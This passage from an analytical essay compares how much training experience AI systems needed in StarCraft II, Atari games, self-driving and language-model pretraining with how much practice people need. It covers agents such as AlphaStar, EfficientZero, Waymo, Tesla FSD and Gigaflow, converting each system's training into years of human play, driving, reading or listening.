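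The LessWrong essay says that a person can become competitive in well under a year of play, but gives no source. If that is right, one main agent had more than 1,100 times as much experience as a person needs to become competitive. None of these ratios account for the prior knowledge that people bring to the game.

### What later systems needed

Few teams could afford to replicate AlphaStar. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that renting the TPUs for one training run would cost about $3.2 million, not counting the experiments needed to find the right settings.

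Han and colleagues had 288 GPUs, and they first followed AlphaStar's method with a league of five agents that all played Zerg. Within five days the agents had settled on a narrow range of units. The researchers then trained some exploiters to specialise in particular strategies and wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as what to build on seeing enemy aircraft. The main agent beat one player from the Master league, the level below Grandmaster, 5–0 after 25 days and another 4–1 after 33 days, though neither player specialised in Zerg. The system generated about 4,500 new steps a second. If its steps were as long as AlphaStar's, the whole league played about 150 years, roughly a ninetieth of AlphaStar's total, and reached a lower level of skill.

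SCC, built by the Beijing company inspir.ai, did better with little play per agent. It learned only Terran, on one map, and imitated 105,034 human games, about two years of play. Each agent then played 30 years, about seven professional careers on the ten-year reckoning. SCC beat two top professionals 2–0 each at a live event. Wang and colleagues compare their 30 years with 200 for AlphaStar, but the 200 is for AlphaStar's first version. The other AlphaStar figures in their comparison, such as 16,000 simultaneous games per agent, are for the *Nature* version. SCC's agents needed about a thirty-seventh of the *Nature* version's 1,110 years of play.

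SCC used much less experience than AlphaStar but probably did not finish much sooner, because inspir.ai had much less hardware to generate play with. SCC ran only 1,000 games at once for each agent and processed about 800 steps a second. At AlphaStar's step length, and with no reuse of data, 30 years of play would take about 37 days, compared with AlphaStar's 44.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) still lists cost as a challenge for StarCraft agents trained this way. Other researchers have tried language models, which learn mainly from text rather than from millions of matches. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o won 65% of its games against a built-in bot weaker than Elite. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this result is a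 poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

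## Atari: people and machines measured on the same games

The ratios for Dota 2 and StarCraft II depend on rough estimates of how long professionals practise. Atari games allow a more direct comparison, because researchers know how long both the person and the program had played before they were scored. The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Researchers mostly use a set of 57 that includes Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man.

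### DQN against a two-hour player

DeepMind's DQN learned these games in 2015 from the screen images and the score, with a new network for each game. Each network saw 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The human scores came from a professional games tester who, according to Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, had about two hours to get familiar with each game. Researchers still use the tester's scores as the standard, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for 26 games. Because points mean different things in different games, researchers convert each result to a common scale:

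**human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (tester − random play)**

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so an agent that earns 16.1 scores 50%.

On those 26 games, DQN's median score was 96% and its mean was 220%, so it roughly matched the tester on a typical game. It had played for 925 hours and the tester for two, an experience gap of about 460 times. The gap was smaller on games where DQN finished far ahead, because it had passed the tester's level earlier in training, and it is undefined on games where DQN never reached that level.

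Later agents beat the tester on more games by playing far more. By 2019, two DeepMind agents, MuZero and R2D2, had beaten the tester on 51 and 52 of the 57 games. On the games they lost, such agents often learned almost nothing. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. In Skiing, the reward arrives only at the end of the run, so a learner can't easily tell that missing a gate early made the result worse. In Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, and random button presses almost never produce them in the right order.

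Agent57 was the first program to beat the human tester on all 57 games. It gave itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and trained a family of 32 strategies that ranged from adventurous to cautious. A separate controller learned which strategy to use at each stage of training. Agent57 used 90 billion frames per game, which is about 47.5 years of play, or more than 200,000 times the tester's two hours. The total for all 57 games is about 2,700 years.

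Two and a half years later, DeepMind's *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented MEME, which needed about a two-hundredth of Agent57's experience, or two to three months of play per game. In Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 3,100 after a billion. Some researchers still train agents on 200 million frames per game, as DQN was. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trained a new agent called Wayfarer on that amount.

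All of these agents beat a tester who had only just learned the game, which is a low standard for human play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, on the scale where the tester scores 100%, human world records average about 123,000% and the best agent averaged about 11,200%. On another scale, which sets each world record at 100% and caps extreme scores, no agent had averaged 80%.

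### The two-hour limit

In 2020 researchers proposed Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives the machine the same practice time as the human tester. An agent gets 100,000 decisions per game, each held for four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The benchmark covers 26 of the 57 games and leaves out Montezuma's Revenge. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the 26 games do not call for advanced exploration or memory.

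The benchmark fixes the amount of experience and measures the score, which is the reverse of Dorner's method. The two can be compared at a score of 100%, where the agent matches the tester. An agent that beats the tester within the limit needed no more play than the tester did, so its experience gap on that game is below one.

The first agent designed for the two-hour limit, SimPLe, learned to predict the game's next images and then practised inside the predicted game. Its median human-normalized score was 14% and its mean was 44%. MuZero had been one of the strongest Atari agents when trained on 20 billion frames, but under the two-hour limit its median was only 23%.

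### How EfficientZero practises inside its own model

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built on MuZero, was the first agent to pass the tester on both measures within the limit. It turns the recent screen images into a compact list of numbers, called a state. One network predicts the next state and the reward from a state and a possible action. Two others estimate how good a state is and which actions look promising.

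Before each move, the program uses these networks to look ahead. It tries an action in the model, gets a predicted state, and tries another action from there, building a tree of possible futures one state at a time. After 50 such steps, the actions it has explored most are usually better than the network's first guess. The network then trains to choose those actions without the search. This is imagined experience, because the program tests most of these actions only in the model.

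*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes the general appeal of learned models, which is that an agent needs real play only to build the model and can then do its long trial and error without any more. But the model has to be good, and with two hours of data MuZero's is poor. MuZero learns to predict only rewards, values and good actions, so it has very little to learn from when rewards are rare.

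Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- They trained the model to make each predicted state match the state computed from the real next image. A state holds hundreds of numbers, so every frame now teaches the model something, even when no points change hands.
- They had it predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, anyone can see that a player who does not move will miss the ball, but it is hard to say on exactly which frame.
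- They corrected for old data. A recording made early in training reflects the play of a weaker agent, so the program relies on a shorter stretch of an older recording and fills in the rest by searching with its current networks.

To see how much each change mattered, they removed one at a time:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without matching predicted to real states | 88% | 34% |
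| Without predicting total reward | 148% | 55% |
| Without correcting old data | 148% | 84% |

The full EfficientZero program beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games. It learned from little experience, but training took about seven hours per game on four GPUs, nearly four times as long as the play it learned from. A person playing at normal speed would have finished the same amount of play sooner. OpenAI Five, by contrast, gathered 250 years of play in a day of training.

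*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to tasks such as controlling simulated robots and changed how it searches. V2 starts with a handful of candidate actions, drops the weaker ones in rounds, and spends its remaining steps on those left. It also uses the search to estimate how good old positions were. Early in training, and for recent recordings, it relies instead on the rewards it received, because an inaccurate model would distort the search's estimates. V2 beat DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose agent that also learns a model, on 50 of 66 tasks.

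On Atari 100k, Wang and colleagues report a mean of 243% and a median of 129%, but their game-by-game scores work out to about 268% and 123%. V2 beat the tester on 15 games, one more than its predecessor did.

### Where it still fails

The averages hide very uneven results. These are some of V2's scores:

| Game | Tester | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
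| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,887 | 62% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 19% |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for almost half of the sum used to calculate the mean. V2 also scored lower than the tester on Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Frostbite and Hero, so it scored lower on eleven games in all.

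V2 does best where points come quickly and depend on fast, accurate reactions. In Private Eye, a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. V2 never scored in Freeway, while the original EfficientZero averaged 21.8. Until a learner finds a reward, it has no rewards to learn from, and practising in a model doesn't help if the model's training data contains none either.

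The failures also depend on the method. BBF, an agent from 2023, uses a large network and reuses its data heavily, and it does not learn a model to plan with. It beat the tester on Kangaroo and narrowly on Chopper Command. It beat the tester on 12 games in all, and its median was 92%.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

No Atari 100k result from 2025 or 2026 discussed here beats V2's averages.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
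|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |
| TWISTER | 2025 | 162% | 77% |
| NASDAQ | 2026 | 93% | 34% |

*Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduced TWISTER and claimed the record among agents that learn a model but do not search ahead when they act. A few months later, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent overall. It also introduced EMERALD, an agent designed to match earlier model-learning agents with less computation. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores well below the human tester on the median game.

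Other work has aimed to make agents more general. Most agents need a fresh network for each game, but *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained a single model on all the games at once and reached a mean of 110%. In the same paper's tests, STORM, an earlier agent that learns one game at a time, reached 114%. One model can therefore learn many games and score nearly as well, but learning them together did not make it much better at any of them.

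In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks by averaging their estimates of how good each action is. They report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores so that a few very high ones cannot dominate. The combined agent scored 96%, against 84% for a single BBF network under the same settings, and used about eight times as much computing time. Making one network about five times larger instead lowered the score to 72% and increased computing time 14-fold. V2's published game averages give an interquartile mean of roughly 126%.

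### Whether Dorner's trend held

Dorner (2021) used published training curves to estimate how quickly sample efficiency on Atari had been improving. The best sample efficiency for matching DQN's median score across the 57 games doubled every 11 months. For matching the scores of three stronger, later agents, it doubled every 10, 15 and 18 months.

Much of the progress in headline scores came from longer training. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when agents could train on any number of frames, but about every 23 months when they were limited to the 200 million that DQN used.

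EfficientZero's results can be used to check Dorner's estimate. Eighty-one months after DQN's publication, EfficientZero slightly exceeded DQN's median on the 26 games with one five-hundredth of the frames. A 500-fold improvement is about nine doublings, or one every nine months, which is slightly faster than Dorner's range. But this comparison makes progress look faster than it was, because the 26 games are easier than the full set and DQN's developers weren't trying to save frames. Dorner notes that just retuning Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, made it more than ten times as efficient when data was scarce.

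The trend does not seem to have lasted on this benchmark. If it had continued for the five years after EfficientZero, sample efficiency would have risen between 10-fold and 64-fold, and an agent would now need only 2 to 11 minutes of play to match EfficientZero's 2021 scores. The 2025 and 2026 agents above used the full two hours, and most scored lower than EfficientZero. Some of their designers were pursuing training that takes less computation or a single model for every game, so this comparison may understate what is possible. Updating Dorner's estimate would require knowing how soon an agent passes an older one's score, which researchers rarely report.

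Dorner had warned that progress could slow if it had come mainly from tuning. He also warned that his curves could not continue for long, because within a decade they would imply that agents learn some tasks instantly.

### Whether imagined experience counts

EfficientZero's two hours leave out its practice inside the model. Its published settings allow a rough estimate of how much that was. The program made 120,000 parameter updates, each on 256 stored positions, and for 99% of the positions it ran a new search of 50 imagined steps:

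**120,000 × 256 × 0.99 × 50 ≈ 1.5 billion imagined steps**

At 15 decisions a second, the program's imagined steps amount to about 3.2 years of play, compared with 1.85 hours in the real game. That is 30 times as many steps as DQN took in its 38 days. The estimate is probably low, because the program also trains on the steps that follow each stored position. But the program learns less from an imagined step than from a real one, since each search looks only a short way ahead and many searches examine nearly the same positions.

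The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that this practice should count in comparisons of machines with brains. He imagined learning the rules of chess from a computer in 15 minutes, then sitting in a chair for 8,000 years and playing against himself in his head. He could then claim to have become good at chess after 15 minutes of play, but nobody would conclude that he was a fast learner. He made the same point about AlphaZero, which he said had trained on 40 million games against itself. He would find it interesting if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and could have played the rest in its head, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it works. Ye and colleagues give a lower figure of 21 million games, which would take a professional who plays five a day about 11,500 years.

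One reply is that the aim is to perform well, so a machine's ability to practise in its head is a real advantage and should count as one, even though people can't do the same. Another is that the chess story leaves out how EfficientZero alternates between playing the real game and practising in its head. Fifteen minutes of chess might not include an en passant capture, a rare pawn move, and no amount of mental play would then teach the rule. EfficientZero keeps returning to the real game, where it meets situations that its model had missed. A third reply is that people may also practise without noticing, for example when the brain replays the day's events during sleep, though Byrnes doubts that this amounts to much practice.

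Which figure to use depends on the purpose. If real practice is slow or expensive, as with a robot, the two hours of real play matter most, because computers can supply the imagined play. Byrnes accepts this. If the purpose is to judge how much a learning algorithm gets out of each step of practice, leaving out the 1.5 billion imagined steps makes EfficientZero seem to learn far more like a person than it does. The human tester could not have fitted three years of mental practice into two hours. Reports of an experience gap based on real play should therefore also give the amount of imagined play.

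### What people bring to a game

The two-hour figure also does not include the tester's prior knowledge, which EfficientZero's networks lacked. Learner drivers have the same kind of knowledge before their first lesson.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps human players. They built a simple platform game, then changed its appearance while keeping its underlying structure the same, so that players could rely less on what they already knew. One version replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, and another added blocks that made it hard to tell which things mattered. Others used textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

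Several of these changes slowed people down considerably on their own. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish the game rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller, related game. Hiding what objects were, or which surfaces were usable, hardly affected the agent, since it had never used that knowledge, but it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

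Familiar-looking objects therefore gave these players at least a tenfold advantage. That is a large part of the 460-fold gap, though the two figures come from different games, so one cannot simply be divided by the other. The full advantage from prior knowledge is probably larger, because the masked game did not remove all of it. Players could still see shapes, steer a character and expect objects to stay where they were.

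Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave a machine some of what people know. Their program, EMPA, assumes from the start that a game contains objects of different kinds, that some of them pursue goals, and that things happen when they touch, but it has to work out each game's particular rules.

EMPA represents its guesses about a game as short programs and uses probability to favour those that best explain what it has observed. Even with only ten kinds of object, there are more than 10^37 possible games. To narrow them down, EMPA plans ways to bring together pairs of objects it has not yet seen in contact. It then uses its best guess to search for a way to win, and rewards itself for steps towards intermediate goals such as picking up a key.

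Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in the style of Atari. They scored each learner by how many levels it completed and how quickly:

**learning efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)**

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

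In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA learned as fast as the median person and finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and had not solved the others after a million. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when DDQN was still acting more or less at random.

Much of EMPA's success comes from how it explores. When the researchers replaced its planned experiments with random ones, EMPA failed badly on games where the player has to do several things in order before learning how to win. Random exploration is also a large part of why agents do so poorly on Private Eye.

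But EMPA had help that the human players lacked. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image, so it did not have to learn to recognise objects. The games were also simpler than Atari's. Most importantly, EMPA expressed its guesses about the rules in a version of the language that the researchers had used to define the games, so the correct rules were usually among the possibilities it could consider. Its step counts, like EfficientZero's, also exclude the futures it simulated while planning. The experiment shows that the right starting assumptions can remove most of a 100-fold or 1,000-fold gap on simple games. But the researchers wrote those assumptions by hand, and EMPA would be of little use in a game that broke them.

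## Driving: a few dozen hours of lessons and billions of miles

Driving is a popular example of the experience gap because most adults remember roughly how many lessons they needed. The LessWrong essay that estimates AlphaStar's experience at 13,300 years also contrasts teenagers, who learn to drive in a few dozen hours, with self-driving systems, which train for years on billions of miles. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, says a teenager practices for about 20 hours, and Byrnes uses a figure of 30.

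Comparing miles with hours requires an assumed speed. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 20 to 30 hours of lessons cover 600 to 900 miles. The essay gives about 200 million miles for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and 10 billion for Tesla's customers, which convert as follows:

**years of driving = miles / (miles per hour × 8,766)**

The results are about 760 years of continuous driving for Waymo and 38,000 for Tesla.

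Both totals have grown since. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, or about 1,030 years of driving. Its fleet adds more than 4 million miles, or about 15 years, every week. Tesla put its customers' total at over 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17.1 billion miles, or 65,000 years) in November 2026, according to a Chinese-language notice from Sina Auto (2026).

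The assumed speed matters more for Tesla, whose customers also use motorways. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026), a vendor's blog post, quotes a breakdown from August in which 5 billion of 13 billion miles were urban. If the urban miles averaged 25 miles an hour and the rest 60, the 13 billion miles took about 38,000 years. Assuming a flat 30 miles an hour gives 49,000 years.

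### Which miles teach the system

A driving system learns from a mile only if a recording of that mile enters the training data and changes the network's parameters. The published totals do not measure how many miles meet this condition.

Waymo publishes its driverless miles as a safety record, which requires a great many miles because serious crashes are rare. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is one in 18 years of continuous driving. Even a system that had stopped learning would have to drive tens of millions of miles before anyone could tell whether it was safer than people. Waymo's cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

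Tesla's 17.1 billion miles come from customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers the car while the driver watches. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that driving without supervision will take 10 billion miles. According to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, he had earlier suggested that 6 billion would be enough. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Approaching 9 Billion Miles* (2026) reports a Tesla enthusiast's claim that Musk meant miles driven by people and used for training, in which case the customers' FSD miles would not count toward the target. The source is weak, but miles driven by people are distinct from miles driven with FSD. Tesla says that people drive its American cars manually for more than 30 billion miles a year, but it is unclear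 how much of that it trains on.

| Miles | Distance | Years at 30 mph | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no human driver, to June 2026 | 271 million | 1,030 | Passenger service |
| Tesla customers using driver assistance, to November 2026 | 17.1 billion | 65,000 | Customers' own trips |
| Tesla robotaxis, to December 2026 | 10 million | 38 | Passenger service, possibly with tests |
| Teslas driven manually in the US, each year | over 30 billion | 114,000 | Customers' own trips |

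The robotaxi figure comes from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, which notes that Tesla did not say whether it includes supervised driving. Three months earlier, Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* a total that covered only unsupervised driving, and that million miles is less than four years of driving.

Tesla's customers have covered 63 times as many miles as Waymo's driverless cars, but Tesla does not lead in driverless service. Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles through February 2026, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. These figures cannot be used to rank the companies' learning methods, because the companies use different equipment and count different kinds of crash. But they show that a fleet's total mileage is a poor guide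 to how well its software drives.

According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles from a model that generates camera and laser-scanner data, and Tesla uses a similar model built from its fleet's video. Each billion miles of this imagined experience adds 3,800 years at 30 miles an hour. Leaving it out understates how much practice both systems have had, though counting every mile Tesla's customers drive probably overstates Tesla's total.

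### Gigaflow: 9,500 years in under ten days

Simulated driving is easier to count when a system trains on nothing else. The largest published case is Apple's simulator Gigaflow, which produces 42 years of driving an hour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles) and 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At their stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000.

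Gigaflow's simulated traffic averages about 12 miles an hour. At 30 miles an hour, the same distance would take 3,800 years instead of 9,500, so a comparison with a real fleet should use the same measure for both, either time or distance.

The cars practise on altered copies of eight artificial maps with 136 kilometres of road in all. Each road user has to reach random destinations and earns rewards for getting there, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane. It loses points for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration. The reward weights vary from one road user to the next. Most drive sensibly, some run lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the reward weights of the car it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to cope with drivers it cannot predict.

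Much of this practice is uninformative because most driving is going straight in an orderly line. The training procedure discards up to 80% of the steps, those where the result was close to what the network predicted, so as little as a fifth of the 9,500 years may have changed the parameters.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the network at several stages on a blocked road, where several lanes of cars had to merge into one. A full run has about a trillion steps, so each step covers about 0.3 seconds and the stages convert to years:

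| Steps of training | Driving time | Behaviour at the blocked road |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11 months | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 9.5 years | Cars avoid collisions but cannot merge across several lanes |
| 5 billion | 48 years | Cars begin to merge, but those in the far lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 95 years | Cars in the far lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | 950 years | Every car gets through without incident |

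A learner driver with 30 hours of lessons can usually manage such a merge, at least slowly.

The finished network beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. CARLA consists of routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes built from recorded real traffic. In Waymax the network had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the network could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into it or because the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

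Gigaflow's cars averaged 17.5 years and over 3 million kilometres between incidents when driving among themselves, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours Gigaflow because the same network controlled every road user, with settings that put safety first, whereas human drivers share the road with careless ones.

The network also did not need to see, because the simulator supplied the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with some noise, much as the Dota 2 interface supplied the state of the game to OpenAI Five. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any sensors on a real car could provide such information. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they have not yet shown anything about physical cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach in a different simulator,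 with the aim of eventually driving in Tartu, Estonia, but its networks did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

Later researchers have tried to add vision. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains networks directly on simulated camera-like views. It replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation called DAgger, in which a teacher supplies the right action for situations the learner reaches. It does this partly because reinforcement learning needs too much experience when the network is large enough to process images.

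A small amount of human driving can help a network trained this way. Cars that learn only from copies of themselves may settle on habits that work among the copies but confuse people. To prevent this, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then penalised their main network for straying far from it during 63 years of self-play. On recorded scenes it had not trained on, the network caused a collision in 0.7% of cases:

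| Training | Collisions caused |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 30 minutes of human driving | 12.5% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% |
| 63 years of self-play alone | 2.1% |
| 63 years of self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% |

The network used less human driving than a teenager's first lesson might contain, but that half hour does not include the 63 years or the recorded maps and starting positions the simulation used. The test was also limited because the other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react.

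### Sixteen years before the first lesson

The usual objection to these comparisons is that a teenager starts the 30 hours of lessons already knowing much of what driving requires. The LessWrong essay describes the lessons as fine-tuning, which is brief extra training for a system that already knows a great deal. By sixteen, a person can judge distances and speeds, recognise a cyclist from behind, and guess that a child may follow a ball into the road. In games, hiding such familiar cues slowed players more than tenfold.

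Patel accepts that the earlier years may count, but argues that even with about 16 years of physical intuition included, the teenager has 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed.

The essay estimates that a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, or 56,000 hours, by age twelve. Four more years at 16 waking hours a day bring the total to about 80,000 hours by age sixteen.

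| System | Hours of driving | Multiple of 30 hours of lessons | Multiple of 80,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla customers using driver assistance | 570 million | 19 million | 7,100 |
| Waymo's driverless cars | 9 million | 300,000 | 110 |
| Gigaflow | 83 million | 2.8 million | 1,000 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 556,000 | 18,500 | 7 |

Patel's range fits Tesla and Gigaflow, but it fits Waymo only if billions of simulated miles also count. None of these multiples shows how much more experience an AI needs to drive as well as a person, because Waymo's cars injure people less often than the average driver does, and the two simulated systems have never driven a real car.

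Counting every waking hour is the most generous way to account for a person's earlier life. Much of childhood teaches nothing about driving, and counting only the relevant hours would widen the gap again. But a fair count would also include the machine's earlier training. Waymo's simulator, for example, is built on Genie 3, a general model for generating virtual worlds, and the mileage totals leave out the data Genie 3 was trained on.

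### Byrnes's matched-experience test

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of human driving practice with Waymo's training data is unfair to the machine, so his argument gives both learners the same preparation. He imagines an existing general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says that no algorithm known today would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

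This answers the objection about earlier life, because the machine now has earlier experience too. The amount of experience is not a great obstacle, since Gigaflow generates 18 years of driving in about 26 minutes. But a virtual world rich enough to replace a childhood would need far more computation per hour than Gigaflow's simple traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues' network needed only half an hour of human driving, but it fails the test because its 63 years of preparation consisted entirely of driving.

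The inference from "nobody has done it" to "nobody knows how" is the weak point. Companies with large fleets and an improving method had little reason to risk trying a different one. In a reply to Byrnes, the essay's author doubts that the alternative would have been easier, but concedes that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a model of the world whose knowledge carries over to new tasks.

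The author guesses there is a 60% chance that a hugely enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent that plans inside a learned model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Nobody has built such a system. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 courses of lessons but less than a quarter of the teenager's 80,000 waking hours. If the guess is right, a machine starting from nothing could need less total experience than a person does.

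### The computer in the car

The enlarged agent would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's cars carry, so the author argues that the main limit on self-driving may be the size of the network that fits in the vehicle. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it stores nothing else. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 4,700 times larger than the biggest network that would fit.

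Scaling laws describe how larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance. On this view, Tesla has to make up for a small network with an enormous number of miles, while a teenager can learn from few miles because the brain is so large. More miles would then bring the small network closer to a performance limit that only better hardware could raise.

The essay calls its equation of synapses with parameters highly uncertain, and Gigaflow complicates the argument further. Its network has only six million parameters and would fit in Tesla's memory thousands of times over, yet it handles dense simulated traffic well. Deciding how to drive seems to need little capacity once another system has located everything on the road, though seeing the road may need much more. Gigaflow's 9,500 years of simulated driving are also consistent with the claim that small networks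 need a great deal of practice, but only a test of larger networks on less driving could show whether size was the reason.

Waymo's crash record suggests that any limit on how well its cars can drive is above the level of the average human driver, at least on the city streets it serves. The car's computer also doesn't restrict what a company can train elsewhere. A large model in a datacentre could learn from a few hours of driving and then teach a smaller one to imitate it, and the essay accepts that a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it.

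Byrnes's test does not require the model to run on a car's computer. A laboratory could let a large model drive a simulated car from a datacentre, or fill a research vehicle with servers. The size of Tesla's hardware could explain why Tesla does not sell a system that learned to drive as people do, but not why no laboratory has demonstrated one. The author's other explanation is that human-like learning will also take more computation in training. Byrnes anticipated both explanations, that the model would be too big for the car and that training it would cost too much, and he rejects them.

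## Language models: lifetimes of reading and hearing

A driving system's miles convert to years of human driving once the speed is known, but text has no set speed. The same training text would take a person 640,000 years to hear spoken and 86,000 years to read.

### Tokens, words and years

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do most of their learning in pretraining, which means predicting text that people have already written. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Four tokens make about three English words. The network reads a passage, gives every possible next token a probability, and then receives the token that really comes next. Its error on that token is called the loss:

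**loss in bits = −log₂(probability the network gave to the actual next token)**

If a network gave the right token a probability of one in four, its loss is 2 bits, and if it gave that token a probability of one, its loss is zero. An optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, then repeats this with more text. As in the Dota 2 system, many GPUs share the work. Every token supplies a correction, so a language model doesn't depend on rare rewards, unlike the Atari agents in Private Eye.

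In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel compares this reading with a human childhood. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour and so takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training text of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. His hourly rate gives a slightly higher human total of about 280 million tokens (210 million words), assuming 16 hours a day for 18 years.

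The million-fold figure applies only to a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, the top of Patel's range. Developers who publish the size of their training text report smaller amounts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, roughly 54,000 and 140,000 times the 280 million tokens in a childhood.

To turn tokens into years, one has to choose a speed:

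**years = tokens × 0.75 / (words per hour × 8,766)**

| How a person takes in the text | 15 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing 2,000 words an hour, without pause | 640,000 years | 1.7 million years |
| Hearing 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day | 960,000 years | 2.6 million years |
| Reading 250 words a minute, without pause | 86,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Reading 250 words a minute, 8 hours a day | 260,000 years | 680,000 years |

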